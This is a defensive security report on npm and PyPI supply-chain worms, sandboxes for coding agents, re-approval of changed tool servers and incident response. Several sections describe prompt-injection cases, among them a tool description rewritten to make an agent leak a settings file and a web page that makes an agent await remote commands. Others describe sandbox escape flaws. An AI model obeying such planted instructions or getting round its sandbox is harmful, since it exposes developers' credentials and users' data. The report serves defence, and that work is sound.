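Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs a dependency's install script only if the project has approved it. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm also no longer fetches packages directly from Git repositories or from web addresses outside the registry unless the user allows it. A package from a Git repository could include a settings file that replaced the Git program, which let the package run code even with install scripts turned off.

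The command `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` lists the packages whose scripts are waiting for approval. A developer can then allow some with `npm approve-scripts` and refuse the others with `npm deny-scripts`. npm saves these decisions in the project's manifest, `package.json`, so colleagues and the build server follow the same list once the developer commits that file. pnpm had made a similar change in version 10, in January 2025.

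Paul McCarty is probably right that many developers will approve the scripts blindly, but requiring approval removes much of the risk even when developers give it carelessly. If 4 of the clinic's 148 packages have install scripts and a developer approves all 4 without looking, the other 144 still can't run one, including any that an attacker poisons next year. A new request from one of those 144 is unusual enough to deserve a person's attention.

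The agent should not answer that request. It needs to edit `package.json` to add packages, so it can also edit the list of approved scripts. The build server should therefore hold any change to that list for a developer to review. Approving a package without naming a version is also risky, because the approval would cover a poisoned release of it.

McCarty also worries, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that honest maintainers whose packages need a script may adopt strange workarounds. Scanners would then encounter more harmless packages that look like malware.

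The new default protects only people who have upgraded. A month after the release, every package infected by the August 4 worm still carried a preinstall script, according to the column in SC Media, and the worm spread widely. Many machines were evidently still running install scripts automatically.

### Miasma and the undeclared build

Miasma is the worm behind the attack on Red Hat's packages on June 1, 2026. A new variant appeared on npm two days later. *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the attacker published at least 286 malicious versions of 57 packages in under two hours. More than 50 of the packages belonged to one maintainer.

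None of these versions declared an install script. Some npm packages contain C or C++ code, which npm has to compile for the user's machine. When npm finds the build file for this code, it starts the build automatically, even if the manifest lists no scripts. A build file can run commands, and the attacker used one to start the payload, so tools that searched manifests for install scripts found nothing.

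Likhith, who works for StepSecurity, installed one of the infected packages in a monitored build job. The malware took a GitHub token about eight seconds after the install command started, and five seconds later it began sending out what it had stolen, too quickly for anyone watching the screen to stop it.

npm's older option for ignoring scripts also blocks these implicit builds, according to Snyk's *Node-gyp Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), so users who had already turned it on were protected during installation. Snyk warns that a later rebuild without the option would still run the payload, and that other package managers may behave differently.

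GitHub announced the changes in npm 12 six days after this wave, and its announcement lists implicit builds among the things that need approval. A block that covered only declared scripts would have missed Miasma. In August, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described a release with three separate triggers that could start its payload during installation. A useful rule therefore blocks any code that a package runs during installation, whichever file starts it.

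### Code that waits for first use

Even if an installer blocks all code during installation, a package's code can still run when a program loads it. On September 23, 2026, several security companies reported an attack that ran code this way. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, identifies the target as MemOS, an open-source system that gives AI agents a memory. The attacker had compromised the MemOS Python package on PyPI and an npm plugin that connects MemOS to the agent OpenClaw. Both installed a program that steals developers' secrets.

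The compromised MemTensor packages ran their payload only after installation. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the plugin started the payload whenever OpenClaw's gateway started and each time the agent recalled a memory. The Python package started it when a program imported the library. Ignoring install scripts therefore did not block the attack, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*. The software company JFrog had already found PyPI packages that fetched their payload on import.

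The plugin also gave the payload the text of the user's prompts and the agent's environment variables, where programs often keep access keys. The host might have been able to withhold the environment variables, but it could not have withheld the prompts, because the plugin has to read a prompt to find the memories that fit it. When a component needs private data to do its job, the host can only limit where that data goes next.

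Accounts differ on how the attacker published the packages. The Hacker News reports that the security company SafeDep found that someone had pushed commits that made MemTensor's release workflow leak its publishing tokens. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that Socket suspected a stolen account, because the npm releases lacked a mark that the project's normal build leaves. Both findings are consistent with an attacker who took a token from the workflow and then published by hand. How the attacker got permission to push the commits is still unknown.

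Most reports call the malware a worm, and it contains code for publishing infected releases on npm and PyPI. But Antipov writes that by September 28 researchers had confirmed only the two MemTensor packages, and that the security company Aikido had found no public repository that the malware had infected.

### Files, network, processes and credentials

A payload can start during installation or weeks later, so a containment sandbox has to cover both installation and later use. The sandboxes that Tensorlake provides for AI agents covered only later use when an infected release of its package came out in October 2026. Developers install the package on their own machines, outside those sandboxes, and the payload ran there. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the attack did not break the sandboxes themselves.

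The sandbox should let installed code write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. This would have stopped SANDWORM_MODE from changing the settings of coding assistants and the Git template in a developer's home folder. Limits on reading matter just as much, because malware can steal data without writing anything. Some files in the project folder should also be read-only. Miasma planted files for Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and Visual Studio Code in its victims' repositories, so that opening the project would run the payload again.

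An installation needs to contact few addresses. In Likhith's test, the legitimate traffic went to the npm registry and the website of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The malware contacted GitHub, first to download a tool and then to upload the stolen credentials. A sandbox that allowed only the npm and Node.js addresses would have blocked both steps. However, Snyk notes that build environments rarely block GitHub because much ordinary work depends on it.

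The npm registry accepts new releases at the same address that serves downloads, so a payload that finds a publishing token can publish from a sandbox that can reach only the registry. Replacing the registry with a download-only company mirror prevents this.

These limits must also apply to every program that the installation starts. Miasma ran its main payload in a separate JavaScript program that it had downloaded, so a monitor that followed only Node.js would have lost track of it. On a build server, Miasma gained administrator rights and read the job's secrets from the memory of another process. Code in the sandbox should not have administrator rights or be able to see processes outside it. Likhith says StepSecurity's own product stops a job when something tries to read that memory, and he had to switch the protection off to watch the malware work.

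Keeping credentials out of the install environment matters most, since a payload cannot steal a token that is not there. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* names the theft of long-lived credentials as the root cause of the Shai-Hulud worm and treats install scripts as a contributing factor. The Trigger.dev case supports this ranking, since the install script ran but found no publishing token.

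Short-lived credentials don't solve the problem if the payload can request them. Unit 42 describes a worm that requests a machine's temporary credentials from cloud providers' internal addresses and collects the identity tokens of build jobs. A sandbox should block access to those internal addresses too.

Registries and package managers can also make a stolen token less useful. The Hacker News reports that from January 2027, npm tokens that skip the second login step will only be able to stage a release for approval, not publish it directly. Version 11.10 of pnpm added a way to store registry credentials that it reads only from the environment or the user's own settings, so a poisoned project file cannot redirect those credentials to an attacker's server. A payload that reads the environment could still take them.

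### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

The developers can enforce these limits in three common ways. Operating-system rules make the kernel, the system's core, block certain requests from a program and from everything it starts. A container gives the program its own set of files and view of running processes, but normally uses the same kernel as the rest of the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs a separate kernel.

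| | Operating-system rules | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program sees | The real machine, minus what the rules forbid | Its own files, plus any folders the user shares | A separate computer, plus any folders the user shares |
| What an escape usually takes | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel | A flaw in the kernel or the container software | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |
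| Common mistake | Leaving the home folder readable | Sharing the home folder, or giving the container control over the container software | Copying real credentials into it |
| Cost to a developer | Starts at once and uses the tools already installed | Needs its own copy of the tools | Needs more memory and takes longer to start |

A virtual machine is the hardest of the three to escape from, but the settings often matter more than the technology. A virtual machine that contains the developer's npm token protects that token less well than operating-system rules that hide it. A virtual machine is worth the overhead for completely untrusted code, such as a suspicious package under test. For daily work at the clinic, operating-system rules or a container should be enough, as long as no valuable credentials are inside.

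### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have sandboxes based on operating-system rules. The companies documented the following defaults in late 2025, so a team should compare them with the version it runs.

In Claude Code, the user turned the sandbox on with a command. Sandboxed commands could write only to the project folder, but they could read most of the disk unless the user blocked certain folders. Network traffic went through a proxy (a program that passes requests on), which allowed only approved domains. The sandbox covered shell commands and the programs they started, but not tool servers or hooks, which Claude Code started separately. If the sandbox made a command fail, the agent could ask to rerun it outside the sandbox through the usual permission check, unless an administrator had forbidden this.

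Codex's usual setting for a project under version control let commands read most of the disk and write to the project folder and temporary folders, but blocked network access. When a command needed more access, Codex asked the user for approval and, if the user agreed, ran the command outside the sandbox. One option turned off both the sandbox and the approval requests.

These defaults have two weak points for package installation. The first is that `npm install` needs the network. If the sandbox blocks access, the agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox, the user agrees, and the riskiest command of the session runs with all of the developer's rights. The clinic can avoid this by letting the sandbox reach the company mirror, or by running the whole agent in a container that can connect only to that mirror.

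The other weak point is read access. A sandboxed payload that can read the home folder will find the publishing token, and may be able to send it out through a domain on the approved list. Anthropic's documentation warned that its proxy did not inspect traffic, and that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` could let data leak. Developers should therefore block read access to folders that hold credentials, even when the network rules look strict.

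### One poisoned library on two laptops

Suppose one of the clinic's developers also maintains a small calendar package on npm and keeps a token on her laptop that can publish it without a second login step. Her agent adds the poisoned date library and runs the website's tests, which load the library.

On the open laptop, the agent has all of the developer's permissions. On the other laptop, the agent and everything it installs run in a container that holds the project and made-up test data. The container can reach only the company mirror, which does not accept uploads. The developer reads the agent's changes, then commits and pushes them herself from outside the container.

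| Step | Open laptop | Sandbox without publishing credentials |
|---|---|---|
| The payload starts | When the tests load the library | When the tests load the library |
| It looks for credentials | Finds her npm, GitHub and cloud credentials | Finds none |
| It sends out what it found | Succeeds | Fails, because it can reach only the mirror |
| It publishes infected releases | Poisons the calendar package | Fails, with no token and no registry that accepts uploads |
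| It tries to survive a clean-up | Changes her assistant settings and Git template | Can leave files only in the project |
| Other people install it | Users of the calendar package do | Nobody does through her account |

The sandbox detected nothing. The payload ran on both laptops, but on the second the worm's loop stopped at the search for credentials. If she had left a token in the project by mistake, the network limit and the missing upload route would still have stopped the worm.

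The library can still alter the website's source code, and she may miss the change when she reviews the agent's work. The lockfile now names the poisoned release, so if she commits it, a colleague who installs from it without a sandbox gives the worm another chance to spread. The library will also run on the live website, where it can read the same patient bookings as the rest of the site. The live server therefore needs its own short list of permitted network addresses, and it should hold no credentials for publishing or for changing the source code.

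A blocked worm may also turn destructive, as the November 2025 worm did when it could neither spread nor send data out. A worm in the container could delete the project folder and the test data. The developer would lose whatever she had not yet pushed to GitHub.

### Escapes

Sandboxes have flaws like other software, and several recent ones were in the agents' own settings and rules. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that in Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, the model's choice of working folder could determine where commands were allowed to write, including outside the project. The flaw did not affect the block on network access. Later that year, Anthropic fixed a flaw in its sandbox software, which had failed to enforce the block on network access when users had approved no domains. Cursor's flaw with hooks also let commands run outside its sandbox.

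Docker and many other systems start containers with a program called runc. In November 2025, its maintainers fixed three flaws that could let a malicious container take control of the machine it runs on.

A list of flaws can't show how often sandboxes fail, because it leaves out the attacks they stopped. Package worms so far have mostly not needed to escape a sandbox, because they ran on machines that had usable tokens and no sandbox. If sandboxes become common, attackers will have more reason to look for such flaws. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox limits the damage from many of them. With the Codex flaw, a payload could have written to the wrong folder but would still have had no token to publish with. A full escape from a container is worse, because the payload can then reach any credentials stored on the host machine. The developer in the example would lose her token if it was still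 in her home folder, so a token that can publish without a second login step should not be stored on the laptop.

### When the work needs the network or a token

The strictest sandbox blocks much of what people want an agent to do. Without a network connection, the agent can't install a package, read current documentation or test a payment service. Without a token, it can't push its changes. Developers who run into these limits several times a day will tend to switch the sandbox off, so there should be a way to do each of these tasks with most of the limits still in place.

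Installing is the easiest case, because the mirror supplies the packages. Tests can use a throwaway database and accounts that control nothing of value. Reading the web is harder to make safe, because any site the agent can contact might also receive data from it. The clinic could run web searches in a separate agent session that has no access to the project or its credentials, and pass only the answer back. That answer may still contain an attacker's instructions, so the main session needs limited permissions even if it never accesses the web.

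To let the agent push changes, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold the GitHub token and add it only to requests that fit a rule, such as pushes to one branch of one repository. The payload then cannot copy the token and use it elsewhere later. While the payload is running, it can still send any request the agent is allowed to send. The proxy should therefore allow pushes only to a branch that has no effect until a developer has reviewed it, and should refuse changes to build workflows.

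Publishing needs a stricter separation. According to the SC Media column, the August worm spread so fast because build servers install other people's packages and also hold publishing tokens. The developer of the calendar package can split this work into two jobs. The first installs the dependencies, runs the tests and packs the release, but has no permission to publish. The second receives the finished archive and publishes it without installing or running anything from it. A poisoned dependency in the first job can't steal the publishing identity or reach her other packages, but it can still add its payload to the archive. Staged publishing lets her compare that archive with the previous release before anyone can install it.

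## Checking again after installation, and responding when a check has failed

The decision to approve a package or skill applies to particular files and depends on what people knew at the time. Both can change after installation. The owner of an approved tool server may alter it, or a researcher may discover in May that a release from April was malicious. A host therefore has to repeat some checks, and its owner needs a plan in case one finds malicious code that has already run.

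### When approval follows a name

Each tool-server entry in Cursor has a name and a command, and Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that the approval applied only to the name. If someone replaced the command under an approved name, Cursor ran the new command without asking the next time the user updated or opened the project, and again every time the user opened it after that.

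According to the advisory in MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), an attacker could exploit the flaw only if they could change either a branch the user was working on or files on the user's machine. That is a real restriction, but a colleague's stolen GitHub access would satisfy it, and package worms collect such access. The advisory rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, and CISA's assessment in the same record listed no known exploitation in early August 2025.

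Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on July 16, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on July 29. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now requires the user's approval again. Users who have to approve such small changes may stop reading the approval prompts.

### Tying approval to the content

The operator of a remote tool server can change what the agent reads without access to the user's project. The host fetches the tool descriptions from the server when it connects, and MCP also lets the server announce a new list of tools during a session. A new sentence in a description can therefore steer the agent even if no file on the user's machine has changed.

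The same remedy works for local entries and remote descriptions:

1. When the user approves a tool server, the host records everything that the approval covers. For a local entry, this is the name, command, arguments and environment settings. For a remote server, it is the address and each tool's name, description and list of inputs.
2. The host arranges these in a fixed order and computes a hash. It stores the hash and the full text where the agent cannot write.
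3. Before every start, and whenever the server sends a list of tools, the host computes the hash again. It does this before the model reads any of the descriptions.
4. If the hashes match, the agent may use the tools. If they differ, the host holds the changed tools and shows the user the old and new text with the differences marked.
5. If the user approves the new text, the host stores its hash. Otherwise the changed tools stay off.

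Suppose the clinic's developers have approved a remote server that looks up postal addresses. The server's description later changes to include a sentence telling the agent to attach the project's settings file to each lookup. A developer would probably spot that sentence if the host marked it, but could easily miss it if the host only repeated the original question.

Some operators reword their descriptions often, and each rewording will interrupt somebody. The host can't safely let small changes through without review, because one short sentence can be the whole attack. To limit these interruptions, a team can avoid servers that change every week.

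### What a hash cannot cover

A hash of a tool-server entry covers only the entry's text, so it doesn't detect changes to the program the entry runs. If the command fetches the "latest" version of an npm package, the program can change while the entry stays the same. The entry should therefore name an exact version, and the host should check that version's hash too. The operator of a remote server can change what it does with the data it receives without changing any of the descriptions.

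A hash also does not cover text or code that the agent fetches during use. The Hacker News reports that the security company Bitdefender found malicious skills whose payloads were on text-sharing sites and in public GitHub repositories, where an author could change them without editing the skill.

The same article describes an attack that did not require installing a malicious skill. A user asked an OpenClaw agent to summarise a web page, and instructions hidden in the page made the agent add an attacker's text to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file in its workspace. The agent then waited for commands from an outside server. Comparing the workspace with a saved copy could have revealed the addition afterwards, but checking a hash of the installed software would not have, because that software had not changed. Limits on the agent's network access and permissions have to protect against malicious content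 that arrives during use.

### Rescanning and withdrawal

ClawHub rescans skills daily and shows the results in each skill's version history. OpenClaw says the rescans are meant to detect a previously clean skill that has become malicious. A verdict can also change while the skill stays the same, for example because an antivirus company has learned to recognise the skill's payload.

When ClawHub blocks downloads of a skill, it protects people who have not installed it yet. Copies already in agents' skill folders stay there unless something on those machines removes them. Package registries have the same problem, since deleting a release from npm doesn't delete it from computers that already have it. AsyncAPI's infected editor extension also stayed on machines after it was withdrawn.

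A host can deal with this by keeping a record of every installed item, with its version, hash and installation date. A daily job compares the record with the registries' current verdicts and published warnings. If the registry has withdrawn an item, the job should disable it and alert a person, but keep its files, because the item may already have run and the files help to show what it could have done.

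The lookup can also happen just before an agent uses something. In June 2026, VirusTotal (2026) described two experimental plugins that let agents consult its verdicts as they work. The plugins are unofficial and unfinished, and the post author's personal AI agent publishes them from its own GitHub account. An agent that is already following a malicious instruction might skip the lookup, so the host should do it instead. The plugin would also be another piece of outside software to check.

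### A scanner that stole credentials

Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, searches code and container images for known weaknesses. Many build systems run it automatically, often with access to valuable credentials. In March 2026, attackers used it to steal such credentials.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when the attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on March 1 and replaced its credentials. But according to the project's advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the team did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time. The replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets.

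On March 19, the attacker published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and moved the existing version tags on two workflow steps that other projects use, one to install Trivy and one to run it. Workflows that used those tags then ran code that stole credentials before starting the real scan. The scan finished as usual, so nothing in the output looked suspicious.

| Malicious item | Time available |
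|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, March 19 | About 3 hours |
| Workflow step that installs Trivy, all 7 tags | About 4 hours |
| Workflow step that runs Trivy, 76 of 77 tags | About 12 hours |
| Trivy container images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, March 22 to 23 | About 10 hours |

A one-day wait would have kept out the new versions but might not have kept out the moved tags, because the attacker copied the dates of the original commits, which Dependabot uses to measure the age of workflow steps. The forged commits lacked the GitHub signatures that the originals had, so a host that compared signatures could have detected the change.

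Workflows that named a full commit hash were mostly safe, but a hash fixes only the version of the component it names, not the version of anything that component fetches. Workflows that used a hash from before April 9, 2025 for the step that runs Trivy were exposed because that older code, though harmless itself, called the installation step by its tag and so fetched the malicious version.

GitHub's website also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua suspects that the attacker deliberately locked the releases after changing them. The lock that protects good releases from tampering can therefore also prevent malicious ones from being corrected.

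Aqua reports no sign that its commercial products were affected, and attributes this partly to the products adopting open-source Trivy releases late and only after a review. The company has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the explanation is plausible because such a delay works like a waiting period.

The European Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal update channels. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, has high confidence that the attacker obtained one of the Commission's cloud keys this way on March 19. It bases this on the timing, the kind of credentials the attacker sought and the Commission's use of the compromised version. The first alerts came five days after the theft. On March 28, the extortion group ShinyHunters published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from websites hosted for up to 71 clients within the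 EU's institutions.

A scanner needs the same precautions as the software it examines. The build server should pin the scanner's version by hash, wait before updating it, and run it in a job without publishing tokens or cloud keys, since a scanner that only reads code rarely needs them.

### From Trivy to CanisterWorm

Within a day of the Trivy attack, a new worm appeared on npm. Researchers called it CanisterWorm because infected machines received their instructions from a "canister", a program stored on a blockchain called the Internet Computer. At first the attacker spread the malware by hand, running a script with stolen npm tokens. A later version searched each victim's machine for tokens and ran the script itself, which made it a true worm. Socket eventually counted 141 malicious files across more than 66 packages, according to The Hacker News (2026).

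The strongest evidence for a link is that the malicious Trivy program contacted the same canister as the worm and had the same off switch. Both did nothing while the canister returned a YouTube address.

Security companies differ in how firmly they attribute the attacks. iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm* reports that Aikido thought the same attacker might be behind both attacks, that Wiz attributed the Trivy attack to TeamPCP, and that Socket did not name a culprit. Socket did suspect TeamPCP in the later TanStack attack. The evidence against the group includes a label in the Trivy malware that reads "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua notes that somebody could have planted the label to mislead investigators, but finds the attribution plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools.

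GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Leafnoise/Mirage package* (2026) states without qualification that the worm originated in the Trivy compromise. This is probably right, since the shared canister points to a common operator, but the canister alone does not show that the first stolen npm tokens came from machines running Trivy.

CanisterWorm also shows that a hash of an installed program misses changes in what the program later downloads. Its installed program asked the canister for an address every 50 minutes and ran whatever it found there. On March 20, the canister was returning a link to a music video. By March 22, it was supplying a working payload, with no change needed to the installed program. By that evening, the canister showed as unavailable because of a policy violation, although researchers had described the blockchain design as resistant to takedown.

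### The agent's own updates

Automatic updates let an agent's maker change the software on every user's machine. Attackers who steal the maker's release credentials can do the same, and their malicious version inherits every permission the user has given the agent. The Commission's experience with Trivy shows that a normal update channel can deliver malware.

Delaying updates can also delay security fixes. Cursor's release notes for version 1.3 did not specifically mention the tool-server flaw, according to Charikov and colleagues. A team that read the notes before deciding when to update would have seen no reason to hurry, and exempting published security fixes from the delay would not have helped until the advisory appeared three days later.

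A host can record the version and hash of an agent update and verify the maker's signature if there is one. A small team can't usefully read the code, but it can test whether the agent's protections still work. When the clinic's developers test the trust dialog after a major update, they can also check that a changed tool-server entry brings up a question and that the sandbox still blocks a forbidden folder.

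The clinic would gain little from delaying updates, since two developers are unlikely to investigate each release in the meantime. A company with thousands of machines has more to lose from one bad update, so it can reasonably try each release on a few machines for a day first, unless the maker has announced an urgent fix.

### What to do after a bad installation

Suppose a published warning names a release that the clinic's agent installed yesterday. Uninstalling it is not enough, because the attacker may already be using stolen credentials from another machine. The developers should respond in this order:

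1. Isolate the machine. They disconnect it from the network and stop any build jobs that ran the release. Because a worm may turn destructive once it is cut off, it may be safer to switch a laptop off than to leave it running offline. This loses evidence held in memory. Suspending a virtual machine preserves that evidence.
2. Establish what ran. The lockfile and the mirror's logs show which machines fetched the release, and build logs and the agent's session history help to show whether its code started. Attackers may also leave traces elsewhere. The Trivy malware, for instance, could create a repository called `tpcp-docs` in the victim's GitHub account. If the records don't settle whether the code ran, the developers should assume that it did.
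3. Replace every credential that the code could reach, working from a clean machine. The list includes keys for tool servers and for the model provider. The developers revoke all the old credentials before creating new ones, which interrupts work but avoids the overlap that the Trivy team left open. They also look for credentials that the attacker has added. At the Commission, the attacker used the stolen key to attach a new one to an existing user.
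4. Remove persistent changes. These can be in agent and editor settings, tool-server entries, instruction files, hooks and the Git template, and on any branch of a repository. The developers also check for background services. CanisterWorm installed one under a name that resembled a database tool, and the operating system restarted it five seconds after it stopped.
5. Rebuild the machine from a clean image. GitLab advises treating any computer with a CanisterWorm package as fully compromised. The developers also clear the mirror and the build caches, which may still hold the malicious files.

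The fourth step is still necessary after rebuilding, because poisoned settings can return from a backup or with the next copy of a repository. Uninstalling the agent won't reliably remove its secrets. Researchers at OX Security found that common ways of uninstalling OpenClaw leave sensitive data behind.

### The credential Grafana Labs missed

Grafana Labs makes software for monitoring computer systems. When attackers poisoned TanStack's packages in May 2026, Grafana's build system automatically installed a malicious release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack*. Grafana detected the malicious activity the same day and quickly replaced many credentials. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed.

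| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11, 19:21 | Malware runs on Grafana's build machines and steals credentials; Grafana replaces those it believes the malware reached |
| May 14, 07:21 | An attacker uses a delivery bot's stolen access to make a malicious commit |
| May 14, 13:28 | The attacker begins copying repositories |
| May 15, 20:57 | An extortion group publishes its demand |
| May 16, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
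| May 16, 17:39 | Grafana confirms the breach and declares an incident |
| May 16, 21:10 | Grafana finishes suspending all its GitHub applications |
| May 17, 23:23 | Grafana finishes replacing or suspending every credential the attacker might have reached |
| May 18, 03:08 | Grafana freezes all non-critical code changes and releases |
| May 26, 10:58 | Grafana finishes reviewing commits and starts to lift the freeze |

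Grafana Labs (2026) explains in its May update that it had missed one token and that a workflow it had judged unaffected was compromised. The first response failed at the second step, establishing what ran, which left the third step incomplete. The stolen access still worked two and a half days after the infection. The copying then went on for 43 hours before the security team heard of it, which happened only because of the ransom demand.

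After declaring an incident, Grafana took three and a half hours to suspend all its GitHub applications. Suspending them on May 11 would probably have made the bot's stolen access useless. But it would also have interrupted automated work across the company when Grafana had only a suspicion, which is why a team may prefer to replace only the credentials it believes were exposed.

The narrower response had far worse consequences. The attacker copied Grafana's private source code and internal business information, including contacts' names and email addresses. Grafana refused to pay the ransom. Its staff then audited 280 GitHub applications, scanned 1,200 repositories and carried out 1,500 security reviews of code changes, plus 2,300 more in one critical repository. The freeze lasted more than eight days before Grafana began to lift it.

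Grafana says that the attacker downloaded its code but did not alter it. But its own timeline records a malicious commit on May 14 and the reversal of changes made by bot accounts on May 17. Mandiant, the security company that audited the investigation, gave the narrower assurance that it had found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories whose code reaches users.

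Grafana let a repository resume normal work only after reviewing it fully and moving it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The clinic can prepare with much less work by listing, for each laptop and build job, every credential it can reach. If malware may have run on one of them, the developers replace every credential on its list without first working out which ones the attacker took.

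## How far checking can slow a worm

The clinic can keep a worm off its own machines, but whether the worm keeps spreading through npm depends on thousands of other publishers. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with R0, the average number of further infections that one infection causes when nobody takes precautions. For a package worm, an infection can mean a publisher whose stolen credentials the worm has used to release poisoned packages.

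### The threshold

Suppose hosts check a share c of all installations, and the checks catch a share d of poisoned releases. The checks then prevent a share c × d of the infections, which leaves

R = R0 × (1 − c × d)

Each round of infections is larger than the one before if R is above 1, and smaller if R is below 1, in which case the worm dies out. R is below 1 when c × d is greater than 1 − 1/R0, so the checks have to prevent more than 95 percent of infections if R0 is 20, more than 80 percent if it is 5, and more than half if it is 2.

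| R0 | Installations checked | Poisoned releases caught | R | New infections in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 87% | 2.6 | 119 |
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 0.6 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 60% | 97% | 2.1 | 40 |
| 5 | 60% | 100% | 2.0 | 32 |
| 2 | 60% | 87% | 0.96 | Fewer than 1 |

The values of R0 are illustrative. The detection rates of 87 and 97 percent come from SkillDetonate's tests on skills and may not hold for packages.

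In the first row, the worm still spreads, but it needs six rounds instead of two to infect 400 publishers, and people can use the extra time to remove it. In the third row, a better scanner would barely help, because even a perfect one would lower R only from 2.1 to 2.0. Only wider coverage can stop that worm. In the last row, R is just below 1, so the worm eventually dies out, but one infection still leads to about 22 others on average before it does.

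### What outbreaks reveal about R0

The best-documented recent case is the worm of August 4, 2026, which StepSecurity calls ChainDrop. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the attacker poisoned 11 packages through one maintainer's GitHub account, and that the worm then poisoned 433 more in under four hours. Those 433 were 26 separate packages and the packages in 14 namespaces (groups of packages that share an owner's name). If each namespace and each separate package has a different publisher, the worm spread from one stolen account to 40 others.

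That count fits very different values of R0. The first infection could have led directly to all 40. If the worm instead spread in three rounds, each infection caused about 3 others, and if it spread in five, about 1.8. Likhith's timeline doesn't show which infection led to which, so nobody can calculate R0 from it. npm's removals also cut the outbreak short, so the worm might otherwise have spread further.

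The number of packages poisoned by the Keyv-linked npm worm is uncertain. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that the security company SafeDep had verified poisoned versions of 79 packages, while Aikido counted at least 868. Outsiders had no complete public list from which to reproduce Aikido's count.

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) instead calculates R0 from a model in which a compromise spreads between AI vendors with customers in common. Each vendor has 41 neighbours. At each step, a compromised vendor has a 10 percent chance of infecting each neighbour and an 18 percent chance of recovering. This gives an R0 of 0.10 × 41 / 0.18, or about 22.8. The calculation shows how an R0 near 20 could arise in a densely connected market, but it is not evidence that any package worm has reached that value.

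### Some installations matter much more than others

In 1991, Kephart and White applied epidemic models to computer viruses and found that a virus persists only if it spreads fast enough relative to the rate at which people remove it. A study of incidents on real PCs, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), supports the idea of a threshold. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were too weak to keep spreading. Viruses also spread more slowly than a simple epidemic model predicts, which the study attributes to people exchanging software mostly within local groups.

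But Kephart and White's early model assumed that every machine had equal contact with the others, and *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* points out that real networks aren't like this. Some have a few hubs with a very large number of connections. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the threshold in such networks falls towards zero, so even a weakly infectious worm can persist.

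In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie account for hubs by using a network's spectral radius instead of its average number of contacts. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which machines are connected. If the cure rate divided by the infection rate is larger than the spectral radius, an outbreak that starts small stays small. If every machine has five contacts, the spectral radius is also five. But if one hub is connected to 10,000 machines that have no other contacts, the average is about two and the spectral radius is 100.

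npm has such hubs. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and that a very small number of stolen maintainer accounts would be enough to put malware into most packages. Machines differ just as much. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) explains that the worm could publish with a stolen npm token only if the token could write packages and skip the second login step. Most infected machines probably held no such token, yet one namespace alone supplied 141 of the 433 packages.

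How much checking slows a worm depends on which installations people check. Suppose that R0 is 5, that a scanner catches 97 percent of poisoned releases, and that 100 machines install one. Ten are build servers that hold publishing tokens and cause 90 percent of the further infections. The other 90 are laptops. Checking only the build servers lowers R to 0.6, while checking only the laptops lowers it to 4.5, because laptops cause only a tenth of the infections. In the formula, c should therefore be the share of onward infections that pass through a check. Using the share of installations would put c at 90 percent for the laptops and wrongly give an R of 0.6. Withholding publishing credentials from the build servers would lower R0 itself, regardless of how many poisoned releases the scanner missed.

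A worm can also spread through files that package checks don't cover. ChainDrop, for example, planted configuration files for coding tools in its victims' repositories, and Datadog Security Labs found that it could add them to up to 50 branches of a repository. If R0 were 5 and one in five infections happened this way, a perfect package scanner would still leave R at 1.

### When everyone uses the same scanner

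A package worm publishes nearly identical copies, so a scanner that misses one will usually miss the rest. The formula doesn't account for this, because it counts each installation as a new chance to catch the worm.

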